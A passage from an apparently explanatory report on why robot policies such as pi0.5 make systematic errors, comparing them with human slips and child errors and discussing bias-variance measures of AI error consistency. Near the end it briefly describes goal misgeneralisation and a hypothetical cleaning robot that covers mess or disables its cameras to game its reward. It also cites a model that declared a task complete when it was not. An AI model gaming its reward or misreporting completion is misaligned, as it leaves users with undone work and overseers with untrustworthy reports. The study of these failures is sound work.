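*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests and concludes that models tend to ignore language completely. The researchers gave an older VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, an empty instruction, and its success on the Object tasks hardly changed. They then changed the requested object, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, and success fell almost to zero across the models they tested. The robots tended to carry on with the original target.

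The training data make it possible for a model to succeed on many tasks without using the instructions. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed this by training a model that never received them. It succeeded on 90% of Spatial attempts, nearly 100% of Object attempts and 86% of Long attempts, close to the scores of the same model trained with instructions. On the Goal tasks it succeeded on only 9.8% of attempts, against 97.4% with instructions, which is roughly the rate expected from guessing among ten tasks in the same scene.

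Lian and colleagues give a bound that explains the difference:

I(i; a | o) ≤ H(i | o)

The left side measures how much the instruction and the movement reveal about each other once the scene is known. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction still is, given the scene. If a scene with a cabinet always comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", the right side is close to zero, and the model gains almost nothing from reading the instruction. The bound explains why a model could ignore language, but it doesn't show whether a model trained with instructions does so.

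There is good evidence that some models encode the instruction even when it rarely determines what they reach for. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and two models that also learn to predict future images. When the instruction named another visible object in the LIBERO-Object scenes, all four still went for the original object in 87–98% of rollouts. A real robot running π0.5 did so in 81% and went for the requested object in 11%. Yet a simple classifier could accurately recover the newly requested object from the models' internal states.

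Jiang and colleagues also replaced instructions with random sentences. This cut π0.5's success from 98% to 12% on the Goal tasks and from 98% to 65% even on the Object tasks. The instruction therefore affects the movement, but this is weak evidence that the model uses the instruction's meaning, because a strange sentence could disrupt the network in the same way as a corrupted image. Chen and colleagues' Goal rollouts are better evidence because changing the instruction led the model to complete a different task, not just to perform worse.

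*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) takes a position nearer to that of Fei and colleagues. It reports that VLAs keep most of their performance on LIBERO when they receive no instruction, and describes the objects from training tasks as visual attractors. But its measurements show that language has some influence. When the instruction changed, the robots' grasps spread around both the requested object and the one from the training task.

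Much of the disagreement over whether policies ignore or misuse instructions comes from how many tasks share a scene. If each scene has only ever appeared with one task, a policy can succeed without using the instruction, and "ignored" is close to the truth. When several tasks share a scene, the policy has to use the instruction and may use it badly. One result does not fit this explanation. When Fei and colleagues removed the instructions, performance dropped sharply only on the Long tasks, although the Goal tasks should be impossible without instructions. For π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, "misused" is the better description because of the switches between tasks.

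To anticipate errors from a robot that ignores the instruction, a supervisor only needs to know what usually happens in that scene. If the robot misuses the instruction instead, the supervisor needs to know every task it has learned and have some idea of which ones it confuses. A group of LIBERO tasks contains ten, but a household robot would have learned far more, and the customer would probably never see the full list. The errors tend to recur, which makes them bias rather than variance, so a customer who has seen one has some warning of the next.

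### Failures on real arms

Two studies of real robots seem to contradict each other about how many failures involve meaning. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on two tasks: putting items in a storage box and closing it, and placing an object on a plate. The robot did each task well when given the instructions one at a time. *APT* then combined them into a single request: put the red tea bag in the box, close the box, then put the pepper on the blue plate. π0.5 failed all 20 attempts. In 12, it did the wrong part of the request or switched at the wrong moment, and in the other eight it chose the right part but got the target wrong. None counted as a failure of physical execution.

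In one of these failures, the robot put both the tea bag and the pepper in the storage box and stopped. The result looks tidy, and of all the errors in these experiments it is the closest to the oven case, because an object ended up in a convenient container instead of the requested place. Xu and colleagues attribute the error to the robot treating the whole request as the storage task, in which everything goes in the box. This explanation doesn't require the robot to have any idea where peppers belong.

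Yu and Qiu, by contrast, found physical problems in nearly all the failures on their inexpensive tabletop arm. Of π0.5's 35 failed attempts, 32 involved an unstable grasp, 32 a repetition loop, and 16 a state mismatch, their only semantic category. Each failure was supposed to have one main cause, but these counts total far more than 35, so most failures must have received more than one label. The figures therefore do not show which cause came first.

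Yu and Qiu's scheme also has no category for choosing the wrong object. The task most likely to reveal such errors was to put a pink block on a plate and remove the others, and π0.5 failed it 18 times out of 20. They recorded an unstable grasp in all 18 failures and a state mismatch in five. Some of those grasps may have been attempts on the wrong block. A policy that cannot hold objects reliably also has fewer chances to put them somewhere wrong but sensible.

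The two studies don't establish a typical share of semantic errors. Xu and colleagues chose a request that tested how the robot parsed language and used tasks it could already perform, while Yu and Qiu used hardware that made holding a block hard. The share for a home robot would fall somewhere between theirs, depending on its arm and how people phrase requests.

### Whether meaning steers the robot

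Habit cannot fully explain π0.5's behavior, because the model can find kinds of objects that never appeared in its robot data. Black and colleagues tested this by asking the robot to move named objects into a drawer, using versions of the model trained with and without web data. With familiar kinds of objects, the web data made almost no difference, and the robot selected the right object 86% of the time either way. With unfamiliar kinds, the web data raised the rate of correct selection from 80% to 94% and the rate of completed moves from 74% to 94%.

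So knowledge from outside robotics does influence what the arm reaches for, but it is less clear what sort of knowledge this is. The web data could have helped the robot recognise a whisk from its name without teaching it where whisks belong. The test could not show whether the robot had learned this, because the request gave the destination. On complete household tasks, Black and colleagues found that leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the score. Recordings from other robots mattered more, even for unfamiliar objects. Without the recordings of stationary arms in many homes, the robot selected the right object only 33% of the time.

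To answer the oven question, we would need to know which objects the robot took when it chose wrongly, which Black and colleagues did not report. If meaning guides errors as well as successes, a robot asked for a whisk should take a spatula more often than a sponge of the same size and colour. The available examples don't show whether robots confuse objects because of their meaning or their appearance. Xu and colleagues saw π0.5 confuse an aubergine with grapes, which they attributed to colour. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system in which a language model gives a robot its commands. The written guidance for that model includes a warning that the robot may mix up a bowl and a pot, which are alike in both shape and use.

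Black and colleagues' results also limit how far the LIBERO experiments apply to the kitchen. Their broadly trained model selected the named object most of the time in rooms it had never seen. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, a model from the same family went for a newly named object in only 13% of Jiang and colleagues' rollouts. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but fine-tuning on narrow demonstrations may create much of the habit that these experiments measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test general use without fine-tuning, or robots that move around. The robot at the oven was mobile, so it differs from the robots they tested in at least that way.

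### Rival explanations of the oven error

The three main explanations for why the robot put the utensils in the oven are knowledge about containers, a habit learned from demonstrations that involved ovens, and the mere nearness of a handle it could pull.

The habit explanation has the most experimental support, because retrieval-like behaviour was the most common result in two different models. But it requires a suitable demonstration in the training data, and nobody has said publicly whether π0.5's data contain one. Physical Intelligence could find out by searching its recordings for ovens, as it later did for air fryers.

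Nearness also has some support as an explanation. In the LIBERO tests with swapped objects, the arm went to the usual place and took whatever was there. A robot with the same tendency might fail to open one handle and reach for the nearest other one. The evidence for knowledge about containers is weaker so far. The web-data comparison shows that such knowledge could plausibly influence the robot's movements, but none of these experiments blocked a robot's destination and recorded where it went instead.

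An experiment could separate the three. It would need a kitchen with two glass-fronted cupboards that have identical handles, and a locked drawer on wheels that can stand beside either one. The experimenters would ask the robot to put away the utensils and vary three things independently:

- One cupboard holds pans and the other holds bottles of cleaning fluid, and the experimenters swap the contents between rollouts.
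- The drawer stands beside the left cupboard in half the rollouts and beside the right one in the other half.
- Two copies of the policy receive extra demonstrations of putting tea towels in a cupboard, with both cupboards empty. One copy sees only the left cupboard in use, and the other sees only the right.

This gives eight combinations, and 25 rollouts of each would make 200. Each explanation predicts a different result.

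| Explanation | Where the utensils go | What would change the robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge about containers | The cupboard with the pans | Swapping the contents |
| Habit from demonstrations | The cupboard used in that copy's extra demonstrations | Using the other copy of the policy |
| Nearness | The cupboard beside the drawer | Moving the drawer |

The causes could also act together, and the results would then show how much each contributed. The experimenters should repeat some rollouts with the drawer unlocked. If the utensils go into a cupboard just as often, the locked drawer was not the reason. They should also save the predicted subtasks and use a policy with a short memory, which is less likely to get stuck at the drawer.

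A preference for the pans would still leave some doubt, because the robot might have learned only to associate utensils with pans, and nothing about storage. The experimenters could check by filling the pan cupboard up to the door. A robot that accounts for how much a container can hold should then stop choosing the cupboard, while one that relies on the association should keep trying to push the spatula in.

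## Comparison with the errors of adults and children

After describing the oven and the dropped plate, Levine told The Peterman Pod that a child might make mistakes like these, and that "now it just needs to grow up." Psychology experiments show that human errors resemble these in form. But people stop making them in ways that have no counterpart in a policy such as π0.5, so the resemblance alone doesn't imply that the robot's errors will fade as a child's do.

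### Habits that take over

Adults also carry out orderly actions in the wrong place. In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist James Reason asked people to keep diaries of their absent-minded errors. In one of his examples, a person on the way to the car stopped on the back porch to put on boots and a gardening jacket, as if to work in the garden. Donald Norman, another psychologist, used "capture" for cases in which a routine takes over after a series of actions it shares with the intended one. William James described such a case in 1890, in which absent-minded people went to the bedroom to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another and got into bed.

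Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, found several patterns in this research. Slips tend to happen when people are distracted, at points where the same situation can lead to different actions. They usually consist of a complete, familiar sequence from a related activity. People also tend to slip from a task they do rarely into one they do often. Other slips involve skipping a step, repeating one or using the wrong object.

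Retrieval-like behaviour in robots looks the same from the outside. Chen and colleagues observed that π0.5 adjusts its movements to the scene while keeping the wrong task, much as the person on the porch can put on the wrong boots without difficulty. But the robot's errors are far more regular. In the labelled Spatial rollouts, π0.5 never went to a newly named destination. A person who sets out for the car usually gets there, and a slip occasionally interrupts a correct plan. A robot that goes to the old place every time probably never selected the right task, so "slip" is the wrong word for its error.

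The oven error doesn't fit the pattern well either. People make slips when their attention is elsewhere, and an obstacle like a jammed drawer would bring it back.

### A network that makes coffee

Botvinick and Plaut built a small neural network to test whether ordinary learning could explain these patterns. At each step, the network receives the features of the object it is looking at and the object it is holding, then selects one action, such as picking something up, pouring, or looking at the sugar. They trained it on four versions of making instant coffee, one of which took 37 steps, and on two versions of making tea. They also gave it 267 single-step examples of what someone could plausibly do with the objects.

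The network needs some memory, because a cup of coffee looks the same with or without sugar. In simplified form, its internal state is

hₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ describes the objects in view and in hand, hₜ is the activity of 50 internal units, and W and U are learned connection strengths. The function σ keeps each unit's activity between 0 and 1. The term U hₜ₋₁ carries information from the previous step, such as whether the sugar is already in.

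The trained network made no errors in 300 test runs. Botvinick and Plaut then added random noise to h after each action to simulate distraction. This disturbed the network's memory of what it was doing, but its information about the objects stayed accurate.

With a little noise, the network made most of its errors at the transitions between subtasks, and these errors involved whole subtasks. It added sugar twice, for example, or left out the cream. Its most common error when making tea was to add cream, a step that belonged to making coffee. Botvinick and Plaut explain that a network in a distorted state responds as it would in the most similar familiar state. After the sugar stage, the states for tea and coffee are so alike that a small distortion can make the network add cream to the tea.

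Practice affected the network's errors as it affects people's. Botvinick and Plaut retrained the network with different mixtures of tea-making and coffee-making and ran 500 trials with each. The odds of adding cream to tea were 0.02 when tea had been five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when they had been equally common, and 0.15 when coffee had been five times as common.

The network also produced a prediction that nobody had built in. A burst of noise in the middle of a subtask caused many errors at the next transition, but the same burst near the end caused none. Botvinick and a colleague later interrupted people making coffee, and found more errors after interruptions in the middle of a subtask than near its end. This result is better evidence for the model than the resemblance between its errors and those psychologists already knew about.

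The match is looser for severe errors. With more noise, the network's behaviour became fragmented, as happens in some patients with brain damage. Omissions were the most common error in both, but they made up 77% of the network's errors at one of these higher noise levels, compared with 30–40% of the patients'.

Critics also doubt that a network like this can explain how flexible people are. Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, argued that explicit goals, which the network lacks, help to cause people's actions. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that the critique had mistaken details of the implementation for faults in the theory. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people adapted routine procedures to new circumstances quite readily.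 By contrast, swapping two objects was enough to make the fine-tuned robots fail most of the time.

Chen and colleagues' lookup account of robot errors is close to Botvinick and Plaut's account of slips. In both, a network in an unfamiliar situation produces the behaviour that fits the most similar familiar one. But the coffee network makes errors when a distraction disturbs its memory, and this cannot explain π0.5's errors, because π0.5 has no equivalent of U hₜ₋₁ and so has no such memory.

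*DeRail* (2026) describes a related pattern in five robot policies. When the researchers disrupted the instruction, the policies often continued with recognisable manipulation, as if carrying out a plausible task. When they disrupted the images, the gripper drifted or moved erratically. These descriptions come from representative rollouts, so they don't show how often each failure occurs. They suggest that a robot, like a distracted person, can lose track of what to do while still moving in an orderly way.

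### Reaching for the old place

Infants of about 8 to 12 months make the A-not-B error, which resembles the robots' failures with swapped objects. In Jean Piaget's task, an adult hides a toy at place A several times, and the infant finds it. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches, and the infant often reaches for A.

Dunn and Bremner (2019), in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, tested 48 nine-month-olds in three groups of 16. The experimenter hid a toy in well A five times, then switched to well B. Each time, the infant had to wait five seconds before reaching. On the B trials, the experimenter looked straight ahead in one group, towards B in another and towards A in the third.

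| Where the experimenter looked | Wrong on the first B trial | Average wrong reaches on B trials | Looks at the experimenter per trial after wrong reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 13 of 16 | 2.75 | 1.45 |
| Towards B | 10 of 16 | 1.31 | 0.76 |
| Towards A | 12 of 16 | 3.00 | 2.29 |

In every group, the infants looked at the experimenter more after a wrong reach than after a correct one. Dunn and Bremner took this to mean that the infants had expected to find the toy where they reached and were looking to the adult for information. If so, a nine-month-old can already respond to an unexpected result by turning to someone who may know better, which π0.5 has no way to do.

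Other researchers have found that infants make the error even when the toy is in plain view at B. This is very close to what the robots did in LIBERO when two visible objects swapped places.

The causes are harder to compare, because psychologists still disagree about what causes the infants' error. Some think the infant's memory of B is too weak to override the habit of reaching for A. Others think memory, movement and the adult's behaviour combine to cause it. In a study by Topál and colleagues that Dunn and Bremner discuss, 81% of infants made the error when the experimenter smiled and talked to them, compared with 48% when the experimenter turned away and 41% when a curtain hid the experimenter. Topál and colleagues concluded that infants treat the friendly demonstration as a lesson about where to find things. But Dunn and Bremner point out that the rates near 50% could also come from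 confused infants reaching at random.

Infants grow out of the error, at least in its simple form, but the age at which they do so depends heavily on the task. *Executive functioning in the first 24 months* (Ramos, Pereira and Baptista, 2026) reviews 53 papers that used the task. One followed the same infants over time and found that 2.8% passed the switch to B at seven months, 45.6% at ten months and 86.4% at 14 months, though the last test used a different version of the task. In another study, with five hiding places, only 9% of 14-month-olds and 29% of 18-month-olds searched correctly on the first B trial.

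### Trying to get into a toy car

Toddlers make a different error, called a scale error, that may be more useful for understanding the oven example. They seriously try to use an object that is far too small, for example by sitting on a doll's chair or climbing into a toy car. Researchers distinguish this from pretending partly by the child's face. *The Relationship Between Children's Scale Error Production and Play Patterns* reports that children making scale errors lack the "knowing smile" of children who are pretending.

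In the usual experiment, a child plays with a full-sized slide, chair and car, leaves the room, and returns to find miniature versions. *Large-scale data decipher children's scale errors* (Hagihara, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2024) combined nine studies of 528 children aged 13 to 41 months, in laboratories and classrooms. Children made at least one scale error in 47% of the observations. The errors became more common with age and then less common. Earlier studies put the peak at around 18 to 24 months.

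More children probably make scale errors than a single session shows. When Rosengren, Gutierrez and colleagues (2009) asked 30 parents to watch for these errors at home for six months, 29 reported at least one.

One explanation for scale errors is that young children cannot yet stop themselves from starting a familiar action. Another is that they misjudge the size of the object or of their own bodies. A third is that as children learn words, they pay more attention to the shape and function that make something a car, and may act on those while ignoring its size. Hagihara and colleagues found that the number of verbs and adjectives a child knew predicted scale errors better than the number of nouns. This suggests that language plays a role, but does not establish what that role is.

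If general knowledge about containers did lead the robot to the oven, the language explanation offers the best human parallel. In both cases, the action suits the kind of object but ignores a property that matters. The child who tries to get into a toy car is right that it is a car but overlooks its size. Similarly, the robot would have chosen the oven because ovens hold things, without accounting for the heat that makes one the wrong place for a plastic spatula.

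None of these experiments involved a child putting anything away or a blocked usual place, so they don't directly test Levine's suggestion about what a child would do. Researchers could test it by asking children of different ages to put utensils away when their drawer is locked, and recording whether the children try another container, leave the utensils out or fetch an adult.

### The errors side by side

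| | Adult slips | A-not-B errors | Scale errors | Retrieval-like robot errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward form | A familiar routine replaces the intended one | The infant reaches for the earlier hiding place | The child uses a tiny object as if it were full-sized | The robot carries out a known task instead of the one requested |
| Likely cause | Distraction disturbs the memory of the current task | Disputed: weak memory, habit, the adult's behaviour | Disputed: poor self-control, misjudged size, a focus on shape and function | In the demonstrations, the same instruction always goes with much the same movement |
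| After a failure or correction | People can usually return to their plan | Infants often reach wrongly again, but most pass simple versions months later | Many children repeat the error over several days, then make it less often | The tendency remains until developers retrain the policy |
| Sign that something is wrong | People notice at least some slips | Infants look at the adult | The child is serious and does not seem to be playing | The robot has no built-in way to ask for help |

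Robot and human errors are most alike in the first row of the table and less alike further down. The diaries show that people notice at least some of their slips, although diaries miss any that went unnoticed. A robot policy can complete the wrong task without producing any signal that it differs from the request. Chen and colleagues could often identify the wrong task from π0.5's internal state, but the robot did not use that information to stop or ask.

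### What a correction changes

Very young children may repeat an error even after it has failed. Rosengren, Schein and Gutiérrez (2010), in *Individual differences in children's production of scale errors*, put four miniature toys in two preschool classrooms and watched 24 children aged 18 to 29 months over ten weeks. All but three made at least one scale error, such as trying to fit on a tiny slide. Half of the children made them on three or more days, and one child made 16, on 11 different days.

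In the weeks when both classrooms were observed, the average number of errors per child fell from 1.0 in week 1 to 0.3 in week 10. Hagihara and colleagues also found fewer scale errors with repeated experience. But as Rosengren and colleagues point out, the children may have learned what the toys were for or lost interest in them. The observers watched through one-way mirrors, so the study doesn't show what happens when an adult explains the problem. A child old enough to tidy a kitchen can understand "never put things in the oven" and the reason for it.

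For a policy like π0.5, a correction lasts only as long as it is visible in the images or present in the instruction. If someone moves the spatula from the oven to the drawer, the network stays the same. A memory system like MEM can help the robot change its approach during a task, but it doesn't alter what the network has learned. Someone could add "not in the oven" to the next request, but the LIBERO results give little reason to rely on the policy to follow an unfamiliar instruction.

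Lasting change requires more training, as with π0.7 and the air fryer. The resulting correction can reach every robot that receives the new version, which is an advantage over teaching children one at a time. More training can also cause new errors, as it did in Chen and colleagues' early attempt with mirrored scenes.

Robots' training data often contain few failures. *LEAF* (2026), a study of whether robots notice and fix their own failures, fine-tuned the policies it compared, including π0.5, on 511 demonstrations, all of them successful. A child at a jammed drawer has usually failed at many things before, and has seen other people fail and try again.

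Levine told The Peterman Pod that it would be "a major milestone" for a robot to keep improving from its own experience in a new setting until it was reliable enough to be useful. The company had already used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, but Levine said that reaching full reliability this way was "not yet a solved problem". So "grow up" describes a research goal, and a household can't expect it to happen just from a year of use at home.

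### What the comparison is good for

The main reason to compare robot and human errors is that the comparison produces predictions. Research on slips suggests that a robot will tend to substitute a task that was common in its training when that task starts with the same movements as the one requested. Developers could test this by training three copies of a policy to put spoons in either the drawer or the sink, with drawer and sink demonstrations in ratios of 5:1, 1:1 and 1:5. They would then ask each copy to use the drawer in a slightly altered kitchen. If the habit explanation is right, spoons should end up in the sink more often as the share of sink demonstrations rises, and the robot should go wrong just after it picks up the spoon.

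The coffee network suggests another test, this one for robots with memory. Developers could briefly corrupt a robot's memory in the middle of a subtask and look for errors at the next transition. A policy without memory should show no delayed effect, unless the disturbance also changed the scene.

Both predictions come from research on adults. The child comparison mainly predicts that errors will fade with experience, which is wrong for a policy that doesn't learn during use. The comparison may still help developers design training. On another podcast, Automated, Levine used the "zone of proximal development", a term from child psychology, to explain which experience is useful to a robot. The term refers to what a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

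The comparison could mislead people who live or work with robots, because they know many things about children that aren't true of robots. A child who can close a toilet lid understands "close the toilet", but π0 managed the task only with more specific wording. A parent can ask a child where the spatula went, but π0.5 keeps no record of where it put anything. Children also get hurt, worry about getting into trouble and want to please, and adults rely on this when they decide what a child can do unsupervised. A robot that puts a spatula in an oven has no fear of heat to stop it from doing so when the oven is on.

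Asked on The Peterman Pod whether capable robots would end human labour, Levine said it was "a mistake to think of robots as mechanical people."

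## Systematic and random error in theory and measurement

π0.5 could repeat the error it made in the oven episode, but a second attempt at the same jammed drawer might also have left the utensils in the sink. People who have seen a recurring error once can expect it and guard against it, but such an error is harder to catch by running the robot again and comparing the results.

### Two robots at a stuck drawer

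Suppose two robots receive the same request in a kitchen with a stuck drawer. Robot A puts the utensils in the oven in 90% of runs and leaves them on the counter in 10%. Robot B puts them in five different wrong places, each in 20% of runs. Both robots fail every time, so both have a success rate of 0%.

The chance that two independent runs make the same error is the sum of the squared probabilities:

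- Robot A: 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82
- Robot B: 5 × 0.2² = 0.20

Now suppose an alarm compares three independent runs and sounds if any of them disagree. It stays silent only when all three match, so the chance that it sounds is:

- Robot A: 1 − (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 0.27
- Robot B: 1 − 5 × 0.2³ = 0.96

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| The best single guess about where the utensils will go is right | 90% | 20% |
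| Two runs make the same error | 82% | 20% |
| The three-run alarm sounds | 27% | 96% |

Robot A's errors are easier to predict than robot B's but harder to detect by repeating the task. Robot A's owner can lock the oven, whereas robot B's owner would have to guard five places. But someone who relied on the alarm would miss 73% of robot A's failures. Taking a majority vote among the three runs would make matters worse, because the vote would choose the oven 97% of the time. Comparing ten runs would raise the alarm rate to 65%, but no number of runs would expose an error that happened every time.

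These figures measure agreement between runs, not how orderly any one run looks. Robot B might carry the utensils smoothly to a different wrong place each time. Each run would be a coherent failure, but the robot's errors would still count as incoherent in much of the research on this subject, where "incoherence" means disagreement between runs.

### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently producing the wrong outcome or by being a "hot mess" whose failures serve no stable goal. Their work came out of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

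error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent.

One version of the calculation uses the Brier score, a squared distance. Each run becomes a list with a 1 for the place the robot used and a 0 for every other place. The right answer has its 1 at the drawer, so any wrong run has an error of 1² + 1² = 2. Robot A's average list has 0.9 for the oven, 0.1 for the counter and 0 for the drawer.

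| | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1² + 0.9² + 0.1² = 1.82 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Robot B | 1² + 5 × 0.2² = 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

In this version, the variance equals the chance that two runs differ. Robot B picks among the wrong places at random, but it scores only 0.40 because it never uses the drawer, and that part of its failure is consistent.

The score also depends on the formula. For their main results on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version based on logarithms, which would give robot A about 0.10 and robot B about 0.74. They report similar overall patterns with either version, but a single score is hard to interpret without knowing the formula.

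### Longer tasks and larger models

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI system would behave in situations relevant to safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

The clearest finding was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to require more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning. Answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as those with less, but their errors were less consistent.

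Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions than smaller ones did. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed about the same or fell as model size increased, though that trend was noisy.

In one of their experiments, which resembles training a robot policy, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Each network then had to continue from its own earlier steps, much as a robot has to continue from wherever its last movement left the arm. Error-incoherence rose with every step, and larger networks reduced bias (systematic error) much faster than variance (random error).

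Hägele and colleagues also averaged several answers to each question. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias didn't change. They note that averaging is rarely practical for actions in the world, because the world usually can't be reset. A robot putting away utensils, for example, can't average several placements.

### Objections to the measure

Within days of the paper's publication, RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the ratio ignores how large the errors are. A model with almost no bias and tiny variance would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as highly coherent. RobertM also argued that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the paper's conclusions about future AI went well beyond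 its data.

One of the researchers agreed with some of this and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. Another defended the paper in the discussion of the post but apologised for sloppy writing in the accompanying blog post. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship with model size "inconsistent" and describe the result for long tasks as their most robust finding.

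That result also has an alternative explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the available answers than a short one. The extra scatter would then come from the questions, and we could learn little about the models from it.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism of the findings on size. The researchers scored invented answers with the original software. A model that answered correctly eight times out of nine got an error-incoherence of 1.000, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine got 0.125. In the standard multiple-choice tests, the overall score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. As a model improves, there are fewer questions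 it gets wrong every time. Such questions add to the denominator but not the numerator, so having fewer of them can raise the score even if the model changes its answer less often.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in each of three families, so the larger models' answers to these questions were more consistent.

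Part of that fall reflects more correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors became more alike. The flaw in the score is less likely to explain the finding on long tasks, because the score rose there even though models get more of those questions wrong, which would tend to lower it.

### What robot tests have repeated

Robots running the same model vary from one attempt to the next. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, scored 1,340 attempts to put a green ball in a basket with a real robot arm, using four kinds of policy, including π0.5. When Cowling tested the same trained model twice on the same ten arrangements, the two results differed by an average of two successes. In simulation, *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) repeated identical scenes and found that the random numbers inside the model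 alone shifted success rates by 2–3%.

Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, reran the winning entry from the 2025 BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge using the same trained model. On three of the 50 tasks, their scores differed from the published ones by more than 27%. They suspect small changes in the simulator's lighting and rendering were partly responsible.

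All of these results concern success or progress, so they can't distinguish robot A from robot B. Cowling recorded how far each attempt got, from starting to move to delivering the ball, but did not classify wrong outcomes. Rasouli and colleagues had eight experts review 500 recordings, which included errors such as the robot putting a shoe in the fridge and a chicken on the shoe rack. But their main count includes each type of failure only once per task, so it doesn't show whether the robot would put the shoe in the fridge again.

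There is some evidence that particular mistakes recur. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), a vision-language model controlled a robot through 800 attempts and failed 63. In 23 of those failures, the model correctly described how to push a cube but declared the task complete with the gripper still closed. The labelled LIBERO rollouts, in which π0.5 kept returning to familiar tasks, also suggest bias. Yu and Qiu also call their tabletop arm's failures systematic, but they mean that the same categories of failure recurred, which is a weaker claim than that the same wrong outcome recurred.

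The closest measurement to the 82% and 20% in the worked example comes from models that only look at pictures. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had six vision-language models follow paths through images and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42–74% of cases, depending on the model. There are too many possible sequences for chance to produce that much agreement. A robot's errors may agree less often because its camera images change as it moves.

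Graham and colleagues point out that even a perfectly consistent agent may give different answers if a question is ambiguous or if the agent has no preference between the options. For example, "Put away the utensils" doesn't specify what to do about a stuck drawer, so a robot that uses a tray in one run and a different drawer in the next may be choosing between acceptable alternatives rather than making an error.

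Robots may not follow the pattern of language models either. Graham and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 contradict itself. One fine-tuned version gave the equivalent of 2.4 equally common positions per question, compared with about 1.06 for ordinary models. Narrow fine-tuning on LIBERO seems to have had the opposite effect on π0.5, which kept taking objects to the same old destination.

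Developers could measure this directly by having a robot put away utensils 30 times in the same kitchen with a stuck drawer, resetting the kitchen each time and recording where the utensils end up. The 30 runs would give 435 pairs to compare. Repeating the test after the robot has done ten minutes of other chores would show whether robots' errors also scatter more on long tasks. None of the robot studies described here did this.

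### One model in many homes

Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure arises in a single unit, for example when a motor wears out. Engineers can estimate how often this will happen but not when. A systematic failure comes from a fault in the design, software or instructions, and can affect every unit exposed to the conditions that trigger it. Replacing the unit with an identical one doesn't help, because the replacement has the same fault.

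Duplicate parts protect well against random failures. If two motors each fail on one trip in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on only one trip in a million. Two computers running robot A's policy offer no such protection. When the drawer is stuck, both would choose the oven 81% of the time, and comparing their choices would reveal a disagreement only 18% of the time.

The same applies to a fleet. If 1,000 homes had robot A and a stuck drawer, about 900 would end up with utensils in the oven. The developer would know from the first report what to expect in the other homes, but every home would have the same fault until an update arrived.

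In Cowling's experiments, one type of network, Diffusion Policy, hardly ever started moving. The problem persisted across ten versions trained with different random seeds and different amounts of data. The demonstrations began with a pause of about three seconds before the operator moved, and the networks had learned to wait. Removing the pause from the training data fixed the problem.

Training more copies had not helped, but using a different design did. ACT, another type of network, succeeded in 37 of 40 attempts when trained on 100 of the same untrimmed demonstrations. A fleet could therefore gain some protection by checking one kind of model against another. The protection may be limited, since Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that the errors of different large models become more alike as the models improve.

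### A wrong goal or a poor fallback

A systematic error may come from a wrong goal. Researchers call it "goal misgeneralisation" when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong purpose. In a well-known demonstration, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which it had to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but often ignored the coin and went to the end.

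*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, uses an imaginary cleaning robot to describe a different problem. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, the robot might switch off its cameras or cover the mess instead of cleaning it up. It has learned exactly what they rewarded, but the reward didn't match what they wanted. Hägele and colleagues separate the two problems by dividing bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended.

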